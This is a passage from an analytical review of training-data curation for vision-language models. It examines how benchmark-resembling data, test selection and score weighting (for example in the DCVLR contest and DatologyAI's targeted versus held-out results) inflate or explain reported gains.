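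Only a small part of the gain came from the search over benchmark scores. Changing the category proportions alone raised the smaller model's average from 56.6 to 57.1. The score on PuzzleVQA, a test with abstract visual puzzles, rose by 7.6 points, while the average across the other 15 benchmarks didn't change. Adding the formula for dividing the budget within categories raised the overall average to 58.2, with gains on many more tests. The ratings in that formula don't depend on benchmark scores, so the gain is less likely to be purely benchmark-specific.

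Xie and colleagues do not describe any held-out benchmarks. Their 16 tests cover the same five areas as the categories they balanced. The transfer to a larger model shows that the recipe works at another scale, but not that it helps on other kinds of test.

### Goal-driven data optimisation

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Convergence*, came closer to evaluation-blind selection. They chose examples for instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model learns to respond to questions and requests. Their method, goal-driven data optimisation, computes six properties of each example without using benchmark questions or scores. One is how much watching the video helps a model predict the answer:

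m = L_blind − L_video

L_blind is the model's error without the video, and L_video is its error with the video. A large difference between them suggests that the example teaches the model to use the video, which should help avoid the text-only shortcuts found in VSI-Bench. Other measured properties include motion, difficulty and whether a question depends on the order of events.

Wu and colleagues used these properties to build four training sets with different priorities. The best one emphasised videos and questions about time and contained 53,300 examples, compared with 512,000 in the uniformly sampled baselines. A model trained on it scored higher than the baseline on four video benchmarks, by 1.38, 1.67, 3.08 and 0.84 percentage points.

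Those gains are probably overstated, because Wu and colleagues measured them against the lowest of four baseline scores on each benchmark. Even if the four runs were equally good, the lowest score would, on average, be about one standard deviation below their mean. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is descriptive and doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

All four benchmarks were held out when the training sets were built, so this is a better test of whether gains carry over than the tests of MixAtlas and DecoupleMix. But Wu and colleagues chose the best of the four sets by its scores on those same benchmarks. That set gained least on LVBench, which uses much longer videos than the training data. Two of the other three sets scored below the reference on LVBench, by 1.36 and 0.32 pp.

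## Instruction data that resembles the test questions

Wu and colleagues chose their video questions without consulting any benchmark, but most instruction data is much more closely tied to the tests. Academic datasets of questions about images usually come in two parts, one for training models and one for testing them. Benchmarks use the test part, and developers of vision-language models routinely add the training part to their instruction data. The model then practises the same kind of question it will be tested on, often with the same wording and style of answer, though this isn't contamination as long as the two parts share no items.

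### Training sets that belong to benchmarks

*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built the vision-language model Idefics3. Developers of such models usually connect a trained language model to a trained image encoder. They first train the combination on captions, illustrated web pages and scanned documents, so that the language model learns to use the encoder's output. Then they fine-tune it on questions and answers.

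The team fine-tuned the model on The Cauldron, its own collection of 50 existing datasets in a common question-and-answer format, and on six additional datasets. The Cauldron includes the training sets of at least six popular benchmarks: DocVQA (scanned documents), TextVQA (text in photographs), InfoVQA (infographics), ChartQA (charts), AI2D (science diagrams) and ScienceQA (school science questions).

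Fine-tuning on such data has a large effect on benchmark scores. Idefics2, the predecessor of Idefics3, scored 57.9% on TextVQA before fine-tuning, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and 70.4% afterwards with none. Its DocVQA score rose from under 55% to 67.3%. Laurençon and colleagues attribute part of the jump to the model only beginning to learn question answering at this stage. For Idefics3, they also generated Docmatix, a set of 9.5 million question-answer pairs about PDF documents, to strengthen document understanding. Idefics3 scored 13.7 points higher than Idefics2 on DocVQA, though some of that gain may come from its newer language model.

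Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set can put a small model ahead of a much stronger one. VQA v2 questions require answers of one or two words. GPT-4V scored 77.2 on the benchmark and Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.8, even when prompted to use this format. MM1-3B-Chat, which has about three billion parameters and was fine-tuned on a mixture that included a little VQA v2 data, scored 82.0. The even smaller moondream2 scored 79.4.

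Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, report a wider gap on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. GPT-4V scored 36.8, while their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.6. On MMMU, the test of expert knowledge, GPT-4V led 56.8 to 42.7. They suggest GPT-4V may have trailed on GQA because the other models had trained on GQA's training set.

### Age gaps in MathVista

MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images and takes many of its questions from existing datasets. In 2024, Laurençon and colleagues compared it with the academic training sets that developers often used for fine-tuning, and found that at least 6.6% of its questions had an image from one of those sets. For 2.2%, both the image and the question were identical or very similar to a training example, which is contamination in the ordinary sense. A model that got all of those questions right only because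 it had seen them before would gain 2.2 percentage points.

The audit also found that at least 6.1% of the questions were versions of "What is the age gap between these two people in the image?" To answer, a model has to recognise the people and know when they were born, or guess their ages well from their faces. KVQA, a dataset of questions about well-known people in photographs, contains many versions of the same question. Fine-tuning on KVQA therefore trains a model on a question that Laurençon and colleagues consider especially hard to answer without such training.

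They didn't measure how much any model gained from KVQA, but a model whose accuracy on the age-gap questions rose from 10% to 60% would gain about 3 points on MathVista without getting any better at mathematics. Laurençon and colleagues recommend removing benchmark images from fine-tuning data. That would remove the copied items, but a model could still learn to answer age-gap questions from photographs of other people.

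### The answer machine

Training on short, benchmark-style answers can also affect how a model responds in conversation. Tong and colleagues noticed in 2024 that a VLM could do very well on question-answering benchmarks but converse poorly, replying to almost everything in a word or two. They called this the "answer machine phenomenon".

They suspected that the instruction data contained too many questions with very short answers, which made the language model forget how to converse. In Idefics3's training data, for example, answers average 3.6 tokens in the VQA v2 training set and 4 in AI2D, while detailed captions written by GPT-4o average almost 700.

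To fix this, Tong and colleagues added an instruction such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." to the training questions that had short answers, so that the model could learn to be brief only when asked. Its benchmark scores stayed the same, while its conversation became much better and it explained its reasoning more often on mathematics problems. The evidence for the improvement is a set of example conversations rather than a measured score, but the difference in those examples is obvious.

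In this case the score reflected a real ability to answer the questions, which the model kept after the fix. But a pleasant assistant and one that said very little scored the same on the benchmarks, so a team that chose its data by benchmark score would have had no reason to prefer the better version.

The MathVista audit and the answer machine both concern models and datasets from 2024. Developers have since made answers longer and more varied, and many add a final training stage based on human preferences. For example, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled FineVision from more than 200 public sources and converted all 24 million samples into conversations. They varied the wording of questions and the format of answers, and had multiple-choice answers include a reason as well as the chosen option. Their totals give an average of about 107 tokens per answer in FineVision, compared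 with about 11 in The Cauldron and 65 in Cambrian-7M, the training dataset for Cambrian-1.

Wiedmann and colleagues also compared FineVision's images with those in 66 benchmarks. They flagged 1.02% as likely copies, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% in three older collections. Retraining without the flagged images lowered FineVision's average score by 1.6 percentage points and the others' by 2.7 to 3.7 points. They still released the dataset with these images, because a match doesn't prove contamination. For example, two charts made from the same template can look like copies even when their numbers differ.

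Before this cleaning, a 460-million-parameter model trained on FineVision averaged 49.6% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for Cambrian-7M and 38.9% for The Cauldron. The Cauldron also contains the training sets for six of the 11 benchmarks, so merely including benchmarks' training sets can't explain FineVision's lead over it.

### Equal practice before the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this sort of preparation "training on the test task", defined it as using knowledge about the evaluation during training, and proposed a correction for it. A developer might add question-and-answer data, rewrite ordinary text as questions, or choose a data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider all of this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but worry that a comparison of two models then reflects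 both what the models can do and how much each was prepared for the test task.

Their correction is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. They took 56 text-only models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. They then fitted a formula to the accuracy A of the models, once with the original models and once with the fine-tuned ones:

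A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used for pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and α is the rate of improvement. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose that date because developers began to mention instruction data and similar practices in pretraining in their reports around then.

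Before fine-tuning, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterward, it was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Fine-tuning had improved the older models a great deal but the newer ones only a little.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a lead deliberately. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, and these models' lead over the untreated versions was slightly larger than the newer models' lead. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference.

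Another experiment found that newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. They had no significant lead over older models on ARC, a set of school science questions, or on HellaSwag when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. It disappeared after all the models had trained on multiple-choice questions. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers scored it without lettered options. Memorised test questions can't easily explain these results, because the questions were the same in both formats.

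Giving all the models the same practice changed the rankings considerably. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average shift was 4.8 places and the largest was 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models, which had instruction data in their pretraining mixture, looked clearly better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia. Afterward, all three families followed much the same trend with computation.

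After the researchers trained the older models on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, larger and longer-trained models still scored higher on MMLU. Pretraining computation explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%.

The newer models' original lead may not have been an illusion. Knowing how to pick a lettered option on MMLU is of little use outside an exam. But GSM8K consists of mathematics problems, and a model that can solve them without further training is more useful than one that first needs 600,000 examples. The GSM8K result shows that the lead took little training to acquire, not that it was worthless. This matters for data curation because a good dataset may owe its value to examples of the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that web text described as "higher quality" may largely be text with more of these examples. They cite DCLM-Baseline, whose filter favours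 pages resembling instruction data.

The correction requires suitable training data for each task, which may be expensive or unavailable, and enough computation to fine-tune every model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) still recommend it as a default part of language-model benchmarking because it makes rankings on related benchmarks agree more closely. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. This version also brought rankings on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

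Nobody appears to have ranked VLMs after giving each the same fine-tuning, although VQA v2 and GQA look like obvious benchmarks to try it on. Brown and colleagues also used fine-tuning in their audit, but to find shortcuts in a benchmark rather than to compare models.

The closest thing to a multimodal example is a small experiment in the FineVision paper, which Wiedmann and colleagues ran for a different purpose. They tested three models on ScreenSpot-V2, where a model must locate an item on a computer or phone screen. Before any extra training, the model trained on FineVision got 20% right, while two SmolVLM2 models, one of the same size and one about four times larger, got none. They then fine-tuned all three on the same set of screen tasks. The FineVision model reached 48%, the larger model 41% and the model of equal size 24%. The FineVision model's lead over the larger model shrank from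 20 points to 7, and on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro the larger model scored 7% to its 6%. But its lead over the model of equal size grew from 20 points to 24. The three models also didn't have equal practice, since FineVision already contained those screen tasks.

### DataComp-VLM

Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *DataComp-VLM*, apply the idea of DataComp to vision-language models. They collected 160 datasets totaling six trillion text and image tokens. The datasets contain captioned images, documents that mix text with images, plain text, and instruction data. Entrants can filter, mix, reformat or resample them to train models with one to eight billion parameters on 6.25 billion to 200 billion tokens. The models are tested on up to 52 benchmarks in nine domains, 33 of which form a core suite.

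Farina and colleagues found that the proportions of the mixture mattered much more than filtering. Wiedmann and colleagues similarly found with FineVision that keeping a broad range of data worked better than filtering aggressively by quality ratings. In DataComp-VLM, mixtures of mostly instruction data beat mixtures of mostly captions, and the advantage grew with scale. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the resulting dataset, DCVLM-Baseline, averaged 63.6% on the core suite, 5.4 percentage points more than with FineVision, which Farina and colleagues describe as the best earlier open dataset.

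Instruction data may beat captions because it teaches more. A caption covers only what its writer chose to mention, while a question can make the model read a small label or count the chairs. But nearly all benchmarks consist of questions, so a model trained mostly on questions has also had more practice at the test task. The models in this comparison are particularly sensitive to such practice. The model card for a smaller version, mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, describes it as a base model for comparing pretraining datasets or for further fine-tuning. A developer would normally teach a caption-trained model to answer questions during that fine-tuning, which can raise scores substantially. Idefics2 gained more than 12 points on TextVQA at that stage.

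The advantage grows at larger scales, which suggests that instruction data really is better. Models learn a format quickly, as they did from the 64,000 examples in the MMLU experiment, so an advantage from format alone should level off or shrink in longer training. This argument assumes that the caption-heavy mixtures also contained some instruction data. A more direct test would be to fine-tune both kinds of model on the same questions and compare them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with text models. If the gap closed, the advantage would have come mostly from practice on questions like those in the test.

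Question format can't explain DCVLM-Baseline's lead over FineVision, because FineVision consists entirely of questions and answers. Visual instruction data makes up only 70% of DCVLM-Baseline, with 15% plain text, 10% captions and 5% illustrated documents. DCVLM-Baseline could still suit the core suite better in other ways, for example by covering the suite's subjects in more favourable proportions. The table shows the model card's breakdown of scores, in per cent, for two models with 2 billion parameters, both trained on 25 billion tokens.

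| Core-suite category | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |
| Core average | 50.6 | 51.7 | +1.1 |

At this size, DCVLM-Baseline is better on average but clearly worse at reading text and charts. Which dataset has the higher average therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. Of the 11 benchmarks that Wiedmann and colleagues used for FineVision, five involve reading text or charts, three test knowledge, and three test general understanding. Weighting the differences in the table by those numbers would put FineVision ahead by about 1.4 points. This calculation is rough because the core suite may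 use different tests within each category, but it shows that a different choice of tests can easily reverse a lead of 1.1 points. A lead of 5.4 points, as with the larger model, would be much harder to reverse.

Repetition could account for part of the larger model's lead. FineVision is much smaller than the pool behind DCVLM-Baseline. Wiedmann and colleagues went through all of it more than once in a run of at most 84 billion tokens (20,000 steps of 512 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens). If the two projects count image tokens in roughly the same way, a run of 200 billion tokens would go through FineVision more than twice, while a run of 25 billion might not finish it once. Goyal and colleagues found that data loses value each time a model sees it again, so some of the widening gap may come from having more data rather than better-chosen data. More data would still be an advantage for anyone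 training a large model.

The 63.6% and the 5.4-point gain both refer to the core suite. Up to 19 of the 52 benchmarks are outside it. They probably include other kinds of task, because the full suite covers nine domains and the model card divides the core into six categories. A lead over FineVision on these benchmarks would be better evidence of broad improvement than a further gain on the core, unless Farina and colleagues also used them to choose the mixture.

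## The DCVLR contest: one benchmark carries the average

A different mix of tests could have reversed DCVLM-Baseline's one-point lead over FineVision. One test accounted for the winner's entire gain of more than seven points in the similarly named DCVLR (Data Curation for Vision-Language Reasoning) contest, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted in 2025. Entrants submitted fine-tuning data, and the organisers trained the same model on each entry with the same settings and scored it on ten benchmarks. Entrants knew only some of the benchmarks in advance, so the results show how far the gain carried over to the others.

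### Rules and results

Oumi, an AI company, ran the contest with Lambda, which rents out computing power. The plans changed several times. NeurIPS's *DCVLR*, an early announcement, described a pool of one million image-text pairs, a fixed model called Molmo and one multiple-choice test, VMCBench. By June 2025, entrants could use any data, according to Oumi's *Compete to Curate Smarter Vision-Language Data* (2025). The contest now had separate tracks for 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and a hidden model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

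The DCVLR website has a single limit of 10,000 examples and an undisclosed model of about 8 billion parameters. Elachqar (2025), in *DCVLR Competition Results*, names three models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Molmo and InternVL3) but gives a baseline only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 38.83% before training on any entrant's data. The winning team, from the University of Hawaii, describes a contest with that one model throughout and puts its baseline at 38.4%. The team's account is Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026), *What Matters in Data Curation for Multimodal Reasoning?*

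The website ranks eight of the 59 teams that registered. The Hawaii team came first with 46.12%, four points ahead of the runner-up. Only three entries clearly improved on the model they started from. The fourth matched it, and the other four made it worse, one by 18 points.

Entrants knew three of the ten tests in advance. On 31 July, two months before the deadline, Oumi (2025) published scores on VMCBench, on OlympiadBench (competition-level mathematics and science problems) and on both halves of LiveXiv, a set of questions about scientific papers. Shin and colleagues name VMCBench and LiveXivTQA as examples of tests known in advance. They don't say whether OlympiadBench was also known, but Oumi's post shows that it was. The hidden tests were Omni3DBench, on spatial reasoning, and six sets of university physics questions.

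The contest score weights every question equally, so the three known tests made up 89% of it. The organisers checked entries for copies of test questions, so contamination probably doesn't explain the winner's gain.

### A source close to LiveXivTQA

LiveXivTQA, the half of LiveXiv used in the final suite, consists of multiple-choice questions about tables. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) set out to make *LiveXiv* a benchmark that models could not have seen in training. They have GPT-4o write questions about tables and figures from recent papers, then discard the about 30% that a text-only model can answer without the image. These steps protect against memorised answers and some text-only shortcuts, but a team can still choose training data that suits questions about tables.

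The Hawaii team started from Walton Multimodal Cold Start, one of five example datasets the organisers released. It contains 10,000 examples from a larger collection described in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025). That collection draws 50,000 questions from 13 academic datasets about geometry, science, charts and tables. Qwen2.5-VL models wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. The training text therefore came from the same model family as the model used in the contest.

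Shin and colleagues say they chose Walton partly because it resembled LiveXivTQA, which they knew about and which carried a lot of weight. They compared the contest model's internal representations of LiveXivTQA with those of three of the example datasets, and Walton's were the closest. BETR also selects data by its similarity to benchmarks, but Shin and colleagues applied the idea to whole datasets. Oumi's July scores also favoured Walton.

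| Fine-tuning data | Examples | VMCBench | OlympiadBench | LiveXivTQA (tables) | LiveXivVQA (figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.1 | 13.2 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| Walton | 10,000 | 78.7 | 13.1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| MM MathInstruct | 10,000 | 80.0 | 7.1 | 57.7 | 73.8 |
| Multimodal Open R1 | 2,000 | 77.1 | 9.7 | 66.7 | 73.4 |
| S1.1 VL | 1,000 | 78.8 | 10.2 | 56.6 | 72.5 |
| LIMO VL | 1,000 | 79.1 | 10.8 | 57.2 | 72.7 |

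The team then filtered Walton by difficulty. They had the contest model answer each question 16 times, with some randomness, and kept the questions it got right at most eight times. They call this range moderately difficult, although it includes questions the model never got right. Scoring all of Walton took about 200 GPU-hours.

The submitted dataset had only about 1,000 examples, 90% of them from Walton. The rest came from CoSyn-400K, a collection of synthetic images with questions, and GPT-4o wrote longer solutions for them.

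### Where the points came from

A test's contribution to the change in the contest score is its share of the 16,640 questions multiplied by its change in accuracy. For LiveXivTQA, this is 7,913/16,640 × 17.7, or 8.4 percentage points. The table applies this calculation to the accuracies Shin and colleagues report, in per cent, and combines the six physics tests.

| Test | Known in advance | Questions | Before | After | Contribution (pp) |
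|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveXivTQA | yes | 7,913 | 56.8 | 74.5 | +8.4 |
| OlympiadBench | yes | 5,929 | 13.4 | 11.7 | −0.6 |
| VMCBench | yes | 1,000 | 79.8 | 78.2 | −0.1 |
| Omni3DBench | no | 501 | 34.8 | 32.6 | −0.1 |
| Physics (six tests) | no | 1,297 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| All | | 16,640 | 38.4 | 46.0 | +7.6 |

The nine tests other than LiveXivTQA together subtract about 0.8 points. The model got 123 physics questions right both before and after fine-tuning. The losses on VMCBench and Omni3DBench could easily be due to chance. The loss of about 100 questions on OlympiadBench is probably real, because it is nearly three times the standard error from question sampling.

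If all ten tests had equal weight, the average would have risen by only 1.3 points, from 24.1% to 25.4%. Without LiveXivTQA, it would have fallen by 0.5 points. But six of the ten tests are on physics, so equal weights give that subject too much weight. If the physics questions count as one test, the average rises by 2.4 points with LiveXivTQA and falls by 1.4 points without it.

LiveXivTQA has a large weight mainly because it has many questions, not because it is important. A language model can write such questions easily, and the first version of LiveXiv had 9,000 table questions from just 250 papers. The hidden tests had so little weight that teaching the model to answer all 1,798 of their questions correctly would have added 9.0 points to the contest score, barely more than the winners gained on LiveXivTQA alone.

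Shin and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that an aggregate score can hide specialisation when it combines held-out tests with tests close to the training data. They also argue that specialising is not inherently undesirable in a contest that weights some tests so heavily, which is fair, since the team followed the rules.

The gain on LiveXivTQA may still be a real improvement at reading tables. The model may have learned from Walton to write out its work step by step, which would help with arithmetic, the hardest kind of table question in Shabtay and colleagues' tests of 17 models (36% average accuracy). This is a more likely explanation than better handling of multiple-choice answers, because the Walton-trained model got worse at LiveXivVQA, which uses the same format. But the final suite had no other test devoted to tables, so its results can't show whether the improvement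 extends to company accounts or train timetables.

The organisers' choice of tests also favoured Walton. They left LiveXivVQA, on which Walton had lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in July, out of the final suite. If they had included it at its original size of 7,328 questions, the same loss would have cancelled about a fifth of Walton's gain on LiveXivTQA.

### The source and the filter

Shin and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to difficulty filtering, but Oumi's unfiltered Walton run suggests that the data source mattered much more. Its July scores on the three known tests, weighted by the number of questions in the final suite, give a total of 47.3% even with every hidden question counted as wrong, which is above the winning score of 46.0%. If its accuracy on the hidden tests had stayed at the baseline, the total would have been about 49%.

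The comparison isn't exact. Oumi's run used ten times as many examples as the winning entry, and the organisers may have changed the training settings after July. The starting model's scores on the three tests also differ by up to 1.2 points between the two evaluations, which is too little to explain a 21.8-point gain on LiveXivTQA.

After the contest, Shin and colleagues tested the filter on its own. They drew 1,000 Walton examples at each of three levels of difficulty and repeated the draw and training with three random seeds. The table shows contest scores in per cent.

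| Level | Correct answers out of 16 | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-difficult | 0–3 | 44.6, 48.6, 48.4 | 47.2 |
| Moderately difficult | 0–8 | 49.0, 49.0, 49.4 | 49.1 |
| Easy | 15–16 | 46.0, 41.4, 44.6 | 44.0 |

Even the easy examples raised the score by 5.6 points, although the model could already answer nearly all of them. They can't have taught it many new answers, so it probably learned a way of working through problems. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* provides stronger evidence of this. It fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and the model's average over four mathematics benchmarks still rose from 40.0% to 45.2%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions instead raised it to 49.5%.

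Choosing moderately difficult examples instead of easy ones added another 5.1 points, so difficulty matters. But a team that didn't filter would have drawn examples at random rather than picking the easiest. Compared with a random selection from Walton, the filter helped mainly on OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.4%. This gain on a much harder test is the best evidence against the claim that the whole result depends on LiveXivTQA.

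But the starting model scored 13.4% on OlympiadBench, so about two-thirds of the filter's 3.2-point advantage only offset the harm from training on random Walton examples. The remaining one-point gain adds less than 0.4 points to the contest score and is small enough to be noise. OlympiadBench was also known in advance, so the improvement isn't evidence of transfer to a held-out test. The improvement didn't help win the contest either, because the submitted dataset scored 11.7%.

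The synthetic examples may be one reason the entry did worse than the later runs, which used only Walton. When Shin and colleagues tried different mixtures, filtered Walton with no CoSyn examples scored highest, and larger shares of CoSyn generally lowered the score.

They also found that balancing the data by subject or by clusters of similar examples was no better than filtering by difficulty alone. That result may not hold elsewhere, because LiveXivTQA and OlympiadBench supply 83% of the contest score. A more varied dataset that helped with physics or spatial reasoning would hardly have changed that score.

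### Seeds, dataset size and other models

The standard deviation across the three runs was 2.3 points for the super-difficult examples, 2.4 for the easy ones and 0.2 for the moderately difficult ones. This includes chance variation in both the examples drawn and the training. The lead of the moderately difficult examples over the easy ones is fairly convincing, since their worst run beat the best run on easy examples by three points. Their lead over the super-difficult examples depends mostly on one bad run. Three runs are also too few to measure a spread well, so the 0.2 may be partly luck.

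Each team could submit up to three datasets, and the leaderboard used the best. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best of three equally good entries would on average score about 2 points above its true level. The Hawaii team's lead over the runner-up was twice that.

Shin and colleagues also varied the number of Walton examples, chosen for their likeness to LiveXivTQA, from 250 to 10,000. Accuracy on LiveXivTQA stopped improving at about 1,000 examples, while accuracy on the other nine tests taken together fell as the dataset grew.

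The evidence for that decline is weak at the largest size, 10,000 examples, which Shin and colleagues ran only once. In Oumi's July run, 10,000 Walton examples lowered OlympiadBench accuracy by just 0.1 points. Shin and colleagues conclude that larger datasets mainly make results more consistent from run to run, but they can't measure that consistency at 10,000 with a single run.

The team also tried its approach on Molmo, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which come from other developers, but with only one or a few runs for each. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by four points, so these checks can detect only large effects. The data may suit other models less well because Qwen2.5-VL models generated the Walton solutions and the filter measured difficulty for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A question that is moderately hard for that model might be trivial or far too hard for another.

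## DatologyAI's vision-language pipeline: targeted and held-out gains compared

The DCVLR score combined tests that entrants knew with tests they didn't, and only a breakdown by test showed where the winner's gain came from. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, published *20/20 Vision Language Models* in May 2026. The paper instead reports separate averages for 11 tests that shaped the training data and 9 that did not. For models with 2 billion parameters, curation raised the first average by 15.4 percentage points and the second by 7.2.

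By those figures, about half of the gain carried over to the held-out tests. But a few tests of one ability dominate each average, so the fraction depends heavily on which tests are included.

### One model, two training sets

DatologyAI trained every model the same way and changed only the data. Each model joins an existing image encoder to a language model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with about 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters in total. The company trained each model for 25 billion tokens, using three random seeds for each setting, and did no further fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences.

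The baseline models trained on about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection that merges many instruction datasets and adds longer, reasoned answers written by AI models. The curated training set starts from the same examples and has the same token budget. The pipeline uses the usual steps of deduplication, mixing, filtering and synthetic generation. DatologyAI adjusted the mixture partly to match a target distribution and tuned the filters to keep rare but useful examples. Some of the synthetic data broadens coverage, and some trains particular abilities.

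DatologyAI gives no thresholds, proportions or amounts of synthetic data, and it doesn't report what each step contributed. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the pipeline. They also can't tell whether the gains came from cleaner data or from synthetic examples made for particular abilities, which are the more likely source of benchmark-specific gains.

DatologyAI openly tailors data to families of tests as part of its business. Its *Technical Deep-Dive* describes a "retrieval-optimized" selection from DataComp's image pool, and the company later presented "classification optimized" CLIP models that did well on ImageNet. A customer who needs retrieval or classification may want this tailoring. The company also has an interest in large gains, since it advertises improvements of up to about 13 points at the same training cost.

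In the 2026 study, a test counts as targeted if its format informed the mixture or the task-specific synthetic data. A held-out test influenced neither, although it may measure a similar ability. The definition doesn't cover filter settings or the choice between finished versions of the pipeline, so held-out scores could still have affected those. The company removed suspected copies of test items from both training sets.

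### Gains on the 20 tests

The table shows scores in per cent for the 2-billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives DatologyAI's measurements of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained with far more computation.

| Test | Group | Baseline | Curated | Gain | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | targeted, grounding | 44.3 | 85.1 | +40.8 | 88.5 |
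| RefCOCOg | targeted, grounding | 38.8 | 79.5 | +40.7 | 82.8 |
| RefCOCO+ | targeted, grounding | 40.0 | 76.2 | +36.2 | 82.9 |
| PixMo Points | targeted, grounding | 1.5 | 19.5 | +18.0 | 9.0 |
| RealWorldQA | targeted | 47.2 | 57.9 | +10.7 | 55.4 |
| TextVQA | targeted | 68.7 | 73.4 | +4.7 | 74.6 |
| DocVQA | targeted | 80.5 | 85.1 | +4.6 | 90.9 |
| CountBench | targeted | 86.1 | 89.9 | +3.8 | 80.4 |
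| MathVista | targeted | 49.8 | 53.6 | +3.8 | 59.7 |
| AI2D | targeted | 70.5 | 73.7 | +3.2 | 74.2 |
| ChartQA | targeted | 78.9 | 81.7 | +2.8 | 76.8 |
| CV-Bench 3D | held-out, spatial | 55.8 | 76.3 | +20.5 | 79.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D | held-out, spatial | 47.2 | 65.2 | +18.0 | 60.0 |
| 3DSRBench | held-out, spatial | 32.9 | 45.9 | +13.0 | 43.2 |
| Brand identification | held-out | 31.5 | 36.7 | +5.2 | 36.7 |
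| OCRBench | held-out | 66.9 | 70.6 | +3.7 | 84.4 |
| BLINK | held-out | 41.7 | 44.8 | +3.1 | 55.7 |
| CAPability | held-out | 60.9 | 61.7 | +0.8 | 71.1 |
| MMBench | held-out | 69.7 | 70.3 | +0.6 | 75.7 |
| DetailCaps | held-out | 63.1 | 63.5 | +0.4 | 63.9 |
| Targeted average | | 55.1 | 70.5 | +15.4 | 70.5 |
| Held-out average | | 52.2 | 59.4 | +7.2 | 63.3 |

Grounding tests require a model to locate something in an image. In RefCOCO and its two variants, the model reads a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt" and gives the coordinates of a box around him. In PixMo Points, it gives points instead. These four tests account for 80% of the targeted gain, which falls to 4.8 points without them. All three RefCOCO datasets use photographs from COCO (*Progressive Language-guided Visual Learning for Multi-Task Visual Grounding*, 2025), so the average counts nearly the same skill three times.

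Scores rose on all nine held-out tests, but the three spatial tests account for 79% of the total gain. Scores on the other six rose by an average of 2.3 points, and three of those rose by less than a point.

The fraction of the targeted gain that carried over to the held-out tests depends on which tests are excluded. It is about half with all the tests included, and also about half without the grounding and spatial tests. Removing only the grounding tests makes the held-out gain larger than the targeted one.

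Comparing targeted and held-out tests of the same ability is more informative. For reading text in images, the targeted TextVQA and DocVQA rose by 4.7 and 4.6 points and the held-out OCRBench rose by 3.7, so about four-fifths of the gain carried over. For general questions about images, the targeted RealWorldQA rose by 10.7 points and the held-out MMBench by only 0.6, which is within the noise. But RealWorldQA has many questions about positions and distances in photographs taken from vehicles, so its gain may belong with those on the spatial tests.

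### Are the spatial gains real?

If the company generated spatial questions because of RealWorldQA, then CV-Bench was a held-out benchmark for an ability the company had targeted. Grounding data could also have helped on CV-Bench, because it teaches a model to locate objects. Either would be useful transfer, since the held-out tests have different questions and formats.

The models may also have learned shortcuts. Brown and colleagues found answer patterns in CV-Bench that a model could learn without seeing the images, and synthetic questions about everyday scenes might teach some of the same patterns. Testing DatologyAI's models without the images would help show whether this happened, but DatologyAI doesn't report those scores.

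The company's own test suite, DatBench, offers some evidence because it leaves out questions that models can answer without the image. On its spatial questions, the curated model gained only 4.3 points, and both models' scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across seeds. The 1- and 4-billion-parameter models gained 6.3 and 6.9 points. All three gains are much smaller than the average gains on CV-Bench and 3DSRBench, but DatBench may test harder or different spatial skills.

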